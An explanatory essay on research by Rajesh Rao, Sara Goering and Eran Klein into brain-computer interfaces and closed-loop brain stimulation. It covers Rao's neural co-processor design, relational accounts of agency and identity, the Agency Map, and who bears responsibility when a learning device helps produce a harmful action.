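# Rajesh Rao, Sara Goering and Eran Klein on agency, identity and responsibility in brain devices

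## Who are Rao, Goering and Klein, and what did each of them write?

Rajesh P. N. Rao, Sara Goering and Eran Klein study brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) at the University of Washington in Seattle. A BCI records brain activity, stimulates the brain, or does both, and links the brain to a computer or machine. Rao is a computer scientist who designs the devices, Goering is a philosopher, and Klein is a neurologist with a doctorate in philosophy. BCIs raise questions about agency (a person's capacity to act on their own intentions), identity (a person's understanding of who they are over time), privacy, and who is responsible for what a device does. All three have written about these questions, but Rao has mostly done so separately from the other two, so a view that seems to be shared by all three may belong to only some of them.

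### The center and its ethics group

The three belong to the Center for Neurotechnology, which opened in 2011 with money from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). It was called the Center for Sensorimotor Neural Engineering until 2018, and older papers use that name. Its engineers, neuroscientists and surgeons work on implants for people with spinal cord injury, stroke and similar conditions. Joseph (2016) reports in *Navigating the Ethics of Neuroscience* that the original NSF proposal included funds for ethics, and that the biologist Tom Daniel went to the philosophy department for help as soon as the grant came through.

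Rao joined the university in 2000. In 2013 he sent a command from his brain over the internet to the brain of a colleague, Andrea Stocco, whose hand then moved to play a computer game. In *Curriculum Vitae*, Rao (2025) dates his time as the center's director and co-director from that year. He was also principal investigator on the NSF grant that paid for the ethics work.

Goering came to Seattle in 2003 with a background in bioethics and the philosophy of disability. According to her curriculum vitae, she began leading the center's ethics research in 2012 and became chair of the philosophy department in 2022 (Goering, 2025). Her background in disability studies shows in the group's priorities. She told Joseph that some people would rather use a wheelchair than strap on a clunky exoskeleton to walk again, and that engineers should hear this before they settle on a design.

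Klein treats people with dementia at Oregon Health and Science University and at the veterans' hospital in Portland. By 2016 he was spending one day a week with the ethics team. The team, now called the University of Washington's Neuroethics Research Group, lists him and Goering as its two leaders.

According to Goering, the center gave the ethics group roughly $800,000 between 2013 and 2019. The US National Institutes of Health awarded Goering and Klein $1.6 million for a study of human agency and BCIs that began in 2018, and another $1.5 million in 2022 for work on the care of people who volunteer for early implant trials.

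### From recording to closed-loop stimulation

A BCI that records needs a decoder, software that turns brain signals into a command. *Towards Neural Co-Processors for the Brain* (Rao, 2018) describes an experiment in which a man with paralyzed arms and legs had 96 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the hand. The decoder matched his brain signals to one of six wrist and hand motions, then stimulated his forearm muscles with electrical pulses to produce that motion. Other devices send information into the brain. A paralyzed volunteer who controlled a robotic hand with brain signals also received stimulation in the brain's touch area, in proportion to how hard the robot's fingers were pressing. The volunteer gripped objects with the right force more often with that feedback than with vision alone.

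Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is much more common. Surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain, and a pulse generator sends electrical pulses through them to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, put the number of DBS devices implanted so far at 300,000 or more. With the older, open-loop kind, a clinician chooses the settings, and the pulses continue regardless of what the brain is doing. A closed-loop device measures brain activity and adjusts its own stimulation in response.

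Fred Foy, a man in his eighties with essential tremor, has an implant that normally runs open-loop, meaning its pulses never stop. The University of Washington's *Between humanity and technology* explains that side effects such as trouble with speech and balance can therefore be constant too. Researchers at the center temporarily loaded new software onto the implant so that it sensed oncoming tremor and switched itself on and off. Foy could still draw a smooth spiral, and when he had to name as many animals as he could in 30 seconds, the device cut the stimulation and he found it easier to talk. The battery also lasts longer this way, which matters because replacing it takes surgery.

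Researchers have since developed closed-loop DBS further in small human studies. Fleeting and colleagues describe a system that changes stimulation strength with each swing of the leg. In five people with Parkinson's disease, it made walking steadier and more symmetrical, and in a double-blind comparison with ordinary DBS, it reduced falls. A second system, tested in three people, switches settings depending on whether the person is sitting, standing or walking.

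### Rao's brain co-processor

These devices still follow fairly simple rules, changing the stimulation when a certain signal rises or falls. Rao wants a more general device, which he calls a brain co-processor, that uses AI to turn brain recordings and outside information into stimulation or commands to machines. The version built from artificial neural networks is the neural co-processor. Rao's main example is a person whose stroke has destroyed tissue between a brain area that forms the intention to move and one that carries out the movement. The device would bypass the damage by recording from the first area and stimulating the second.

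The obstacle is that nobody knows the right stimulation pattern. A neural network ordinarily learns from examples of correct output, and here there are none. What the researchers do know is the correct *behavior*, say a hand arriving at a cup. Rao's answer is to use two networks:

1. Researchers first deliver many different stimulation patterns and record the movement that follows each. They train one network, the emulator, to predict the movement from the pattern.
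2. The patient then tries to reach a target. The second network, the co-processor proper, takes in the recorded brain activity X and puts out a stimulation pattern Y, which causes a movement Z.
3. The system computes the error between Z and the intended movement Z′.
4. It passes that error backwards through the emulator, whose settings stay frozen, to work out how Y should have differed. It then carries the correction on into the co-processor and adjusts the settings there.

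Repeating this many times amounts to searching for a co-processor C such that M(C(X)) is close to Z′, where M is the fixed emulator. The emulator is needed because the training method, backpropagation, calculates how a small change in the stimulation would change the result. That calculation is possible through a network whose connections are all known, but not through a living spinal cord. The co-processor can therefore learn well only if the emulator predicts well.

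Rao also expects the brain to change. When one neuron repeatedly fires just before another, the connection from the first to the second tends to strengthen, so a device that keeps pairing activity in one area with stimulation in another might help the brain build its own alternative pathway. He suggests that doctors could eventually remove the device in some cases.

Bryan, Jiang and Rao (2023) tested the design on a simulated brain in *Neural Co-Processors for Restoring Brain Function*. They used a model of three areas of the monkey cortex involved in grasping, with 100 artificial neurons in each area. Other researchers had fitted the model to data from monkeys picking up objects. Bryan and colleagues damaged the model in various ways and let a co-processor learn to stimulate what remained. The co-processor brought the simulated grasp 75 to 90 percent of the way back to healthy function,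 and it kept adjusting as the model brain changed. Simpler emulators failed because they could not capture how the effects of stimulation build up over time.

In this result, one artificial network steered another, and the paper describes a significant gap between that and use in a living brain. In 2018 Rao wrote that nobody had yet validated co-processors in animals or people, and in 2023 such tests were still future work. The evidence from living brains comes from simpler, related devices. These include closed-loop DBS and a commercial implant that detects the start of an epileptic seizure and stimulates the spot where it begins. In four monkeys, another device improved memory on the harder trials of a matching task by predicting activity in one part of the hippocampus from activity in a different part, then supplying the predicted activity through stimulation.

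The co-processor makes the ethical questions harder. A clinician picks the settings for open-loop DBS and can explain why, but no one picks the particular pattern a trained co-processor uses to move the hand, and its network may keep changing after the patient goes home. Rao also lists possible uses beyond movement, including unlearning traumatic memories, connecting areas that process emotion, and adding to the brain's knowledge and skills.

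### Who signed what

Goering's own publication list, which runs to May 2025, has no entry that names all three, though three entries, from 2017, 2019 and 2021, shorten their author lists and may include them. Rao is named once, for a 2016 report that he and Goering wrote with six others about a workshop held in 2014 by US and German research funders. The report touches on users' control and selfhood as well as engineering. Klein took part in the workshop but did not co-write the report.

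Rao returned to ethics in a 2023 book chapter on the social implications of co-processors, which includes proposals on legal liability and security. He wrote it with Andreas Schönau, a former postdoctoral researcher in Goering and Klein's group and the first author of a 2021 paper he wrote with them on the dimensions of agency. Schönau could easily have brought the group's ideas into the chapter, but Goering and Klein did not co-write it, so its proposals are Rao's and Schönau's.

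Goering and Klein often publish together. Goering's publication list includes 26 articles and chapters that they co-wrote between 2015 and 2025, along with four short commentaries. These include interview studies with people who have brain implants or might one day want them, and several papers on relational agency, the view that other people (and on some accounts devices) partly build and sustain a person's agency. Goering has also published without Klein, including a 2014 commentary on whether a person with deep brain stimulation (DBS) is still the same "me" and a 2016 article with the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste calling for ethical guidelines. *Why We Need Community-Based Participatory Research (CBPR) in Neuroethics* (Pham, de Leeuw and colleagues, 2026) lists Goering and Klein as co-authors, but not Rao.

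### Philosophers with desks in the lab

The ethics group did much of this work inside the engineering labs. Goering and a few graduate students began by reading the existing literature. They then interviewed every principal investigator at the center, asked what ethical problems each of them foresaw, and pointed out others. By 2016 the team had a full-time postdoctoral philosopher, a full-time research assistant and three part-time fellows in Seattle, with a fourth at MIT who joined meetings by video.

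The research assistant's post was unusual because it placed a philosopher in an engineering lab. Howard Chizeck, an electrical engineer who ran the center's BioRobotics Lab, had asked for an ethicist, and Tim Brown, then Goering's doctoral student, had a desk there for four years. Brown ran speech and mobility tests during Foy's sessions, then asked Foy whether his moods had changed and whether he had ever felt that his actions were not his own. Foy disliked the word "cyborg" and said, "I'm me, and this is a tool that helps me." Goering and Pham (2018) report in *Bioethics in a Neural Engineering Lab* that the philosopher in this post co-authored most of the lab's papers. Goering also sat on the dissertation committees of two electrical engineers, one of whom wrote on privacy and BCIs.

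Goering and Pham write that they wanted the engineers to see them as colleagues rather than as "ethics police" or helpers with the paperwork for research approval. That took years of ordinary contact, much of it unrelated to ethics. They also had to explain philosophy in plain language and change direction when the funder demanded a new scientific focus.

The main evidence on whether the ethics work changed the science comes from interviews with researchers who had worked at the center during its ten years of NSF funding, reported by Tubig, Brown and colleagues (2024) in *From an ethics 'side dish' to 'your modus operandi'*. The scientists described a culture in which people had come to expect ethics throughout research and design. They found it useful that the philosophers offered several ways of working together, and thought they had become better at spotting ethical problems themselves.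 Goering similarly said in a talk at Georgetown University that many of the scientists had rethought what they considered important in their work, according to The Hoya's *Center for Neuroengineering Hosts Seminar on Ethics Integration in Neuroscience Research*.

I'd expect much of this to be true, but it is soft evidence.

Goering and Klein were among the authors, so the group was studying its own work by interviewing people who had agreed to collaborate with it. Interviews like these can show that scientists valued the arrangement and believe it changed them, but not what the same labs would have built without a philosopher present. The scientists told Tubig and colleagues that the effect is hard to measure.

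In The Transmitter's *Every neuroscience lab needs an ethicist*, a scholar who joined the center's labs in 2014 lists joint papers, talks and shared teaching as useful milestones, but argues that none of them captures a change in a lab's culture and that many projects rely on stories instead. Goering's own example is a story about a neuroengineering student who emailed her to discuss the ethics of a new project before submitting the research proposal. Other researchers have still taken up the model. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, a 2026 article on assistive technology for older people, counts the center among the projects that set a new ideal for the field by including an ethicist or a whole ethics team on the development team.

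## Can a closed-loop brain device change its user's agency and sense of self?

A person whose closed-loop device helps them move may be unsure afterwards how much of the movement was theirs. Moritz, Ruther and colleagues raise this worry in *New Perspectives on Neuroengineering and Neurotechnologies* (2016), a workshop report that Rao and Goering co-authored. Outsiders can't tell which co-authors drafted the ethics section.

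The worry mixes what a person can do with what it feels like to do it. In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) describe a woman with Parkinson's disease whose implant lets her move better but feels alien to her, so her agency has increased even though her sense of agency has decreased. Feelings can also mislead in the other direction. Schönau, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency* that someone may become more impulsive after deep brain stimulation without noticing, even when the change baffles their family.

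Moritz and colleagues think a device's effect on agency depends a lot on what the device is for. A seizure detector can run in the background and leave the person freer to get on with life. But when a closed-loop BCI helps generate an arm movement, and engineers have built in automation or safety limits, the user may wonder whether the movement was fully her own.

Psychiatric devices don't fit neatly on either side of this contrast, because they run in the background, as a seizure detector does, but change the moods and motives that a person acts from. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all of them working on trials of adaptive, or closed-loop, DBS. One researcher imagined a patient who says that a tremor "doesn't represent me", then compared tremor with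 mood, anxiety and energy, which are much closer to a person's core.

### Who should control the settings?

Moritz and colleagues suggest letting users choose when and how the device operates, without going through a doctor or researcher. But they warn that users may prefer settings that make them feel good without relieving any symptom.

The difficulty is most serious when the electrodes stimulate the brain's reward circuit, as they do in some treatments for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Some of the researchers who spoke to Muñoz and colleagues were reluctant to give these patients much control, but would give more to people with essential tremor, whose electrodes are outside that circuit. Too much stimulation of the reward circuit can cause mania and risk-taking. A patient who turned it up could then lose some of the judgment needed to turn it down, so being able to adjust the device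 might leave patients with less control over the rest of their behavior.

Many users may not want the control anyway. Klein, Goering and colleagues published interviews in 2016 with people who had open-loop DBS, and according to Muñoz and colleagues, most preferred that clinicians keep primary control of the settings. This is a problem for the 2016 report's proposal, but it doesn't show that the same people would be happy to hand control to an algorithm, because they know their clinician and can ask why a setting has changed.

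In some trials, patients carry a controller that switches the device from adaptive to conventional stimulation. This helps only if they realize that something is wrong. One researcher described a device that mistakes a patient's wonderful weekend at a family wedding for the start of hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood, and reduces stimulation, so the patient's depression or OCD symptoms return. The patient might well attribute the symptoms to the weekend ending. Another researcher suggested that the device could alert the patient before reducing stimulation and let them override the change. That seems workable for some movement symptoms but would be a poor design for seizures, where, as Tesink and colleagues note, waiting for approval could do harm.

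### Identity or autonomy?

Moritz and colleagues report that some scholars see BCIs as a threat to personal identity or authenticity, while others think these worries are really about autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life. The two views can lead to different judgments about the same patient, such as a woman who becomes far more outgoing after treatment for depression. If identity is what matters, the size of the change is itself a reason for concern, whereas a concern for autonomy may allow even a large change so long as she understands it, endorses it and still directs her own life.

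Patients' reports don't settle whether a brain device changes agency or sense of self. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) quotes people with Parkinson's disease who said they felt "like a robot" or "like an electric doll" after deep brain stimulation. The philosopher Françoise Baylis saw a possible threat to agency in such remarks, because a person's actions might come from direct manipulation of the brain instead of from their own intentions and beliefs. The remarks could equally be complaints about feeling unlike oneself. Richter also describes a case that two philosophers interpreted differently. Felicitas Kraemer, relying on a single patient's testimony, thought it was about authenticity, while Walter Glannon thought it was about autonomy.

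### The relational account

Goering and Klein's answer begins with other people. They developed it in *Staying in the Loop*, a 2017 article written with the psychiatrists Darin Dougherty and Alik Widge, and Goering, Brown and Klein (2021) extended it in *Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency*. The 2017 article concentrates on psychiatric DBS, where automatic adjustment could take people "out of the loop" in parts of life that they expect to control consciously. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

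1. People do not act entirely on their own. Family, friends and carers help them form intentions and carry them out. A paralyzed woman who tells a carer which shirt to put on her is still the one choosing what to wear.
2. People have no fixed, essential self that any change would destroy. Identity develops over time, and others help to shape and maintain it.
3. Other people's involvement can support someone's agency or take it over. Friends can do either.
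4. A brain device can play a similar part in someone's agency.
5. So the fact that a device contributes to an action doesn't show that it threatens the user's agency. One has to look at how it contributes.

Goering, Brown and Klein draw on disability theory to compare the device with a carer. They describe the user and the device as sharing a kind of co-agency, and argue that users need skills for acting with such assistance.

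The comparison with a carer gives a fairly good test of whether a device supports its user's agency. A carer who lifts a cup when asked supports the person's agency, but one who decides that the person has had enough coffee displaces it, even if the cup moves smoothly. Fred Foy's tremor device seems to support his agency, because he wanted to draw and talk, and the stimulation (or the pause in it) made that easier.

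Tesink and colleagues describe an imaginary patient, X, whose device looks more like the second. X agrees to adaptive stimulation for depression, on the understanding that it will act on the brain's serotonin system, as her antidepressants did. After several months of learning, the algorithm starts stimulating the dopamine reward circuit instead. This prevents a depressive episode, but X becomes euphoric and impulsive and has less self-control. The result might look like success on a depression questionnaire, but on the relational account it should count as displacement, because X never chose this change and her weakened self-control makes it harder for her to object.

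Unlike a device, a good carer can also explain what they did, notice that the person is upset, and apologize. Schönau and colleagues, who include Goering and Klein, make a similar point about trust. On many philosophers' accounts, trusting someone means counting on their good will or their commitment to one's values, and devices have neither. Schönau and colleagues conclude that devices are not, on the face of it, candidates for trust, although a device can affect how much its user trusts herself.

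In *Deep brain stimulation and relational agency*, Bluhm and Cabrera (2020) explain that Timothy Brown, who had the desk in the BioRobotics Lab, regards stimulators as more than props but less than full fellow agents, and thinks users must sometimes negotiate with them. It is hard to see how anyone could negotiate with an algorithm that adjusts itself every second without giving any sign. The alert and override button would therefore matter a great deal on Brown's view, because the alert would give the user something to respond to and the button would give them a way to respond.

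In *Relational Agency*, a commentary on the 2017 article, Morar and Skorburg (2017) broadly support the approach but make two objections. The first is that a device isn't necessarily as acceptable as a friend, even if both do similar things for someone's agency, because anything that can strengthen a person's agency from outside can also weaken it. They illustrate this with two people from the 2016 interviews. The same openness to stimulation made it possible for one to say, "I'm me without depression," and for the other to begin to wonder "what's me and what's the depression, and what's the stimulator".

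This objection is only partly fair, because Goering and colleagues had written that neural devices can threaten agency as well as enhance it. But they gave little guidance on how to tell early on which is happening, and a patient deciding whether to have brain surgery would want to know that.

The second objection is to the claim that people have no essential traits. Morar and Skorburg cite experiments by Nina Strohminger, Shaun Nichols and others, in which people consistently regarded changes in someone's moral character as more disruptive to identity than changes in memories, preferences or desires. Someone who turns from generous to stingy seems more like a different person than someone who forgets their childhood. Morar and Skorburg direct their argument specifically at relational theories. If other people's perceptions help to make someone who they are, then it matters which changes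 other people perceive as the deepest. Morar and Skorburg don't claim that the experiments reveal what identity is, but they recommend that studies of DBS users include questions about moral change.

That is a good objection, and the group's later work comes somewhat closer to it, though it may not have been meant as a reply. In 2021 Schönau and colleagues wrote that feeling authentic requires some relatively stable core components as well as the ability to change, but they don't single out moral character.

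Tesink and colleagues raise a different problem, which is whether the device is a separate agent or part of the user's own agency. If it is separate, unwanted stimulation can violate the user's rights much as another person's interference could. If it is part of the user's agency, that complaint seems to disappear, because people ordinarily hold rights against others and not against parts of themselves. A very well integrated device would then leave its user with less to complain about when it went wrong, which can't be right in practice. The relational account doesn't have to accept this result, because two agents can act together closely for years and remain separate, as a carer and the person they help can.

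### A map of agency

*Staying in the Loop* deals mainly with agency and identity. To connect these with other effects that researchers usually study separately, Schönau and colleagues drew an "Agency Map" with the user surrounded by four dimensions: responsibility, privacy, authenticity and trust. Each dimension goes with an ability the user needs. They put agency ahead of autonomy because a person must be able to act before anyone can ask whether the action was self-governed.

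They explain the map through three fictional patients. One, Armando, is a 56-year-old man who has lost his speech to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys control of the muscles. An implanted BCI lets him express several dozen words and ideas. When his friend Sam visits unannounced, Armando doesn't want company and considers selecting "friend" and "leave". He decides against it and chooses "TV" and "sit", but the device outputs "leave" and "friend" anyway. Armando follows up with "error" and the invitation he meant to give, but Sam is a little hurt and Armando is ashamed.

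On the map, privacy depends on being able to negotiate who has access to one's information, decisions and body. Armando had no chance to negotiate, and a passing thought that most people would have kept to themselves reached the one person he wanted to keep it from.

Responsibility depends on intentional control. Armando thought of the words but decided against saying them, so it is unclear whether hurting Sam was something he did. Whether anyone is to blame is a further question. The device may even change whether he thinks he did it. Schönau and colleagues warn that a BCI can act on a brain signal before the person has endorsed it, and that the person may then come to believe they had intended the result.

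Authenticity depends on fitting one's past, present and hoped-for future into a continuous understanding of oneself. Armando may have to ask whether he is now a man who says hurtful things aloud. The device's design affects the answer, because a slower version might make fewer mistakes. He would have to decide whether he would rather be quick or careful.

Trust here mostly means self-trust. After the visit, Armando may not trust himself to have a private thought without the device sending it out. He could start to avoid thinking about his friends while they are in the room, and his privacy problem would then limit what he lets himself think about.

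The argument for the map is that fixing one of these problems can worsen another. Rachel, another of the fictional patients, has a spinal cord injury and controls a robotic arm with her brain signals. If the arm pounds the table, stored records might help show whether she or a malfunction caused it, but other people could then inspect those records. Someone studying only responsibility would probably consider the records a solution.

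The third patient, Cora, has closed-loop DBS for depression. She goes to a funeral, the device detects a certain pattern of brain activity and increases stimulation, and she doesn't feel sad. She can't tell whether the device caused this or she cared less about the dead person than she had thought. Schönau and colleagues don't discuss privacy in her case, although her device records her brain activity too. The story resembles a real one from the 2016 interviews, in which a woman described going to a funeral after her open-loop device was programmed. Morar and Skorburg return to her case because feeling the right emotion, to the right degree, is part of a person's moral life.

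Schönau and colleagues also outline the Qualitative Agentive Competency Tool, an interview guide based on the map. A clinician might ask Cora whether the device has affected her ability to make sense of herself across important events. The questions still have to be adapted to each device and illness.

Rao and Schönau adopt the map only briefly in their 2023 chapter, and the detailed argument for it remains in the 2021 paper.

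Zawadzki (2021), in the commentary *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency: The Narrative as Unifying Mechanism*, finds the map valuable but thinks it lacks an account of what holds the four dimensions together. One theory explains the sense of agency through the motor system, which predicts how the body will move and compares the prediction with what happens. This might explain why a robotic arm feels wrong, but not why someone feels responsible for poisoning a household by working a water pump. That depends on whether they knew the water was poisoned and what they were trying to do. Zawadzki argues that people connect what they know, intend and do by telling a story about themselves, and that the map needs narrative to connect its dimensions. This seems right for Cora, who is trying to work out what her missing sadness means for her understanding of a whole relationship. It is less obviously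 right for the split second in which Rachel's arm moves, and Zawadzki allows that self-trust may depend on both narrative and motor prediction.

Richter, writing five years later, credits the map with turning abstract ideas into questions that researchers can put to patients. But he thinks it reverses the order of dependence, because behavior counts as an action only if the person can take some attitude toward it as their own, and that already involves autonomy. He distinguishes operational, strategic and moral autonomy, and argues that devices can have the first two but not the third. On this view, someone whose personality changes drastically after stimulation may still act intentionally and autonomously at the lower levels, which makes it hard to say whether the actions are authentic. Much of the dispute is about what "autonomy" means. Schönau and colleagues use it for self-governed action,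 while Richter's lower levels include what animals and machines can do.

### How good is the evidence?

The 2016 interviews pointed to concerns about control over the device, the ability to express an authentic self, and relationships. One participant said that whenever they felt unwell, their family now told them to flip a switch or have the settings adjusted. This change in the relationship came from the family's behavior rather than from the stimulation itself, and a study of the participant's mood alone would have missed it. However, the participants had open-loop devices, so the interviews are better evidence about living with DBS than about living with a device that adjusts itself.

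BCI users have described their experiences more positively in interviews. Johannes Kögel, Ralf Jox and Orsolya Friedrich reported in 2020 that users saw themselves as "active operators" and valued what the devices let them do. This fits the relational account reasonably well. But someone deliberately operating a BCI would probably feel more in control than someone whose stimulator changes their mood while they are doing something else, so applying the finding to closed-loop psychiatric DBS would require more evidence.

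Of the 23 researchers in the study by Muñoz and colleagues, 57 percent raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation, 30 percent about effects on personality and identity, and 91 percent about data privacy and security. One researcher said that patients trusted the team and did not seem to feel that their agency was in question. The percentages measure the concerns of people building the devices, not how often patients are harmed. Some of the concerns about personality were about mania or hypomania in people with OCD, a side effect that clinicians can look for without a theory of the self.

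The most damaging criticism of the debate came in 2018, when Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued in *Deflating the 'DBS causes personality changes' bubble* that philosophers had built a large literature about changes to personality and the self on very few first-hand studies. If they were right, some of the theories above were explaining an effect whose frequency nobody knew. Gilbert didn't conclude that the effect was imaginary. A year later, he, Klein, Goering, Brown and two others published an instrument for recording what it is like to use an implanted brain device, which was a more useful reply than more argument would have been.

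Evidence is still scarce. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* (Starke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed interview research with users and found a critical gap on agency, self-perception and personal identity. Concern is much easier to find than evidence. Another review, *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies* (2025), cites 17 works for the worry that neurotechnology could undermine users' agency.

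Closed-loop trials could provide better evidence. Where patients can already switch between adaptive and conventional stimulation, researchers could ask each patient the same questions about control, authenticity and self-trust after a few weeks on each, ideally without telling them which one was running. They could also ask a spouse or close friend, who may notice a change before the patient does.

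## Who is responsible for an action that a brain device helped to produce?

Doubt about whose action it was matters more when the action hurts someone. In their 2023 chapter, Rao and Schönau point out that a co-processor uses AI to adapt and learn, so after an accident or a crime it may be unclear whether the user gave a voluntary command or the AI caused the movement. They call this a responsibility gap, a term for cases where someone is harmed but no person or company clearly meets the conditions for blame or liability. They list the user, the device, the manufacturer and the software developer as candidates for responsibility.

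Imagine a man whose co-processor moves his hand after a stroke. A friend passes him a glass of water, and his hand closes too early, while her fingers are still around it. The glass breaks and cuts her. Rao and Schönau's proposal for dealing with accidents like this has five parts:

1. Map the kinds of control that users have over their devices.
2. Work out what users can do with a device and how the AI might interfere, then draw up agreements on who is at fault for which actions.
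3. Place full responsibility only on trained users, and only for actions that one can reasonably expect them to carry out, much as society holds only licensed drivers fully responsible.
4. Free the company from liability, except for manufacturing defects.
5. Let courts maintain panels of AI experts to investigate whether the company is at fault because of how its algorithm behaved.

Rao and Schönau cover this in one paragraph and don't work through a case. They offer the driver rule as an example of what an agreement might contain, so they may be less committed to it than to the mapping. They also don't say who would make the agreements. A contract between the patient and the company could settle responsibility between them, but the friend with the cut hand didn't sign it, so her claim would depend on legislation or a court.

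### One broken glass

Suppose the man has finished his training and sees the glass coming. He hurriedly gives a clear command to close his hand, and the co-processor does what he wanted. Under the proposal he is fully responsible. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020), in *When Thinking is Doing*, would probably agree, because they would treat most BCI-mediated action as ordinary action and ask how much control the person had, what they could have foreseen and what they intended. But they note that the law often defines an act as a willed bodily movement, so someone who steers a wheelchair with brain signals might not legally have acted at all. They find that absurd and want lawmakers to broaden the definition. The problem is probably smaller for the man with the glass, since his own hand moved.

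The case is harder if he had only a stray thought, perhaps picturing himself closing his hand as the glass approached. According to Rainey and colleagues, a vague intention can resemble a command closely enough to trigger a device that is working normally, because nobody knows how to identify the point in brain activity at which a plan becomes an action. In *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, Mehta (2025) divides the process into an intention X, an imagined movement M and a visible effect Y. A user may imagine several movements at once, and the device may act on another of them, M′, instead of M. Mehta argues that the resulting movement can be voluntary yet unintentional.

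Under the proposal, the man probably wouldn't be fully responsible, because even a trained user can't reasonably be expected never to imagine closing his hand. But nothing in the device is broken, so unless a panel decided that the algorithm was too sensitive, the friend would have nobody to hold responsible.

Brown, Moore and colleagues, including Goering but not Klein or Rao, raise a similar problem in *Personal Responsibility in the Age of User-Controlled Neuroprosthetics* (2016) about a patient whose stimulator might respond to a mere urge to speak. They observe that the law doesn't hold people accountable for thoughts and urges alone, but they leave open whether the patient would have a duty to avoid situations where the wrong thought could be dangerous.

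A confirmation step might prevent some of these accidents. Rainey and colleagues suggest that a speech device could play the words to its user before saying them aloud. For movement, they think an extra step could overburden people who already find the device tiring, and could prevent them from acting quickly. With that delay, the man might drop glasses instead of crushing them.

Now suppose that the co-processor's AI has changed over months of helping him pick up cups from a table. It has learned to start the grip slightly early because that makes him less likely to knock them over. Nobody chose this timing, he hasn't noticed it, and it works well until someone else's fingers are in the way. On any sensible reading of the proposal, he isn't at fault and the device has no manufacturing defect, so responsibility depends on what the panel decides about the company.

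Responsibility is easiest to assign when the device is defective. If a cracked wire sends a false signal, the company is liable. Brown and colleagues would also clear the user of blame, as long as he didn't know about the problem. If his hand had been clenching for no reason all week and he reached for a glass anyway, he would presumably share the blame.

Brown and colleagues consider another cause that Rao and Schönau leave out, a mistake by the clinician. In their example, a clinician accidentally reduces the maximum stimulation that a patient's implant can deliver. Unaware of this, the patient pours coffee for her husband, begins to shake, and burns his hand. She is not at fault, and the manufacturer may not be either. A clinician who set the stroke patient's device to respond to very weak signals could similarly cause the broken glass, so an agreement on fault would have to cover clinics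 as well as companies.

### Can the company be exempt and also at fault?

The proposal's last two parts conflict as written. In US product liability law, a manufacturing defect usually means that a particular unit differs from its intended design, as with the cracked wire. An algorithm that picks up a bad habit by learning exactly as its designers intended is more like a design defect, and Brown and colleagues list faulty design separately from manufacturing defects. The panel's findings about the algorithm would therefore make a difference only if the company were liable for more than manufacturing defects, and Rao and Schönau's proposal frees it from that liability.

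The simplest fix is to treat the panel's finding as a second exception, so that the company is liable for manufacturing defects and for any fault the panel finds in its algorithm. Rao and Schönau probably mean this, since they introduce the panels as an addition to the other rules. But the company would then have much less protection than the fourth part seems to offer, and most of the remaining protection would apply where the user was at fault anyway.

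The panel would also need a standard for what the company should have done, such as testing the device with objects passed from hand to hand, limiting how far the timing could shift, or warning the man. Its experts might establish that his grip had been starting a little earlier each week, but that would show the cause without settling whether the company was at fault. In Rao's design, the experts could inspect the emulator that the co-processor learns from. If the company let the emulator go out of date as the man's brain changed, the device could have learned from bad predictions, and a panel might reasonably call that negligence.

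But the company might have taken every reasonable precaution. The panel would then know what happened and still have no one to blame. Rao and Schönau trace the responsibility gap to the difficulty of determining who caused an action. Expert panels are a good response to that difficulty, but they are not much help when the cause is clear and nobody was careless. A rule that the company pays regardless of fault, or an insurance fund, would help the injured friend more than a better investigation.

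### Is the user like a licensed driver?

The mapping in the first part draws on Schönau's earlier paper, *The Spectrum of Responsibility Ascription for End Users of Neurotechnologies* (2021), which distinguishes how a machine makes control possible from how its user exercises that control. Its framework also considers the condition that the device treats and the individual user's experience. This is hard to combine with a license, which a user either has or lacks, because control comes in degrees. One stroke patient may need help only to strengthen a weak grip, while another can't move the hand at all without stimulation. Both could pass the same test and still differ a lot in what they can prevent the hand from doing.

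Brown and colleagues describe a more gradual training process. Their fictional patient, Janet Parsons, has Parkinson's disease and an implant whose stimulation she can raise or lower by thought. She begins with constant, low stimulation, practices in the clinic by making a cube on a screen grow and shrink, and takes control at home only after several weeks. Until then she has a duty not to use the device unsupervised. If she harms someone because her training was inadequate, whoever should have trained her shares the responsibility. Once she is competent, Brown and colleagues presume that the clinic and other institutions no longer bear much responsibility for what she does, but they allow for a period of overlap after she goes home.

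Even a trained user can make a bad choice. Janet is driving her misbehaving grandchildren and wants to scold them. The stimulation impairs her speech, so she lowers it. Then she sees debris on the road, but the stimulation takes several seconds to build up again. She hits the debris and another car, whose driver breaks a leg.

Brown and colleagues treat this as a question of negligence, and their answer depends on the type of device. With constant stimulation, Janet could rely on her hands being steady, so she could drive. With a device that adjusted itself unpredictably, she might have to act as though she had no implant, which would mean not driving. With a device she controls, she may be able to drive if she is skilled, but she should avoid turning it down while driving. This reasoning could mean that the stroke patient shouldn't take a glass from anyone's hand while his co-processor is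 still unpredictable. Avoiding one glass is a small restriction, but it would become a large one if he also had to avoid shaking hands or holding a child.

Rainey and colleagues had already used the driver comparison in 2020 and raised a doubt about it. A skilled driver needn't understand the engine, so not understanding an algorithm is no excuse in itself. But they question whether someone who only steers a car that otherwise drives itself once started is really driving, or can be held to account like an ordinary trained driver. A BCI user may likewise know how to trigger a movement without controlling how the device carries it out.

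The comparison with driving has another problem when the device keeps learning, because a car's brakes work much the same way from one day to the next. Brown and colleagues would have patients demonstrate their competence again after any change to the device's programming. That is manageable when a clinician makes an occasional adjustment, but a co-processor might adjust itself many times a day. Engineers could wait until the patient's next appointment to install the changes and then test him again, so that he would be using a device he had practiced with. But the device would adapt more slowly to changes in his brain, and that adaptation is a large part of why Rao wants a co-processor to learn.

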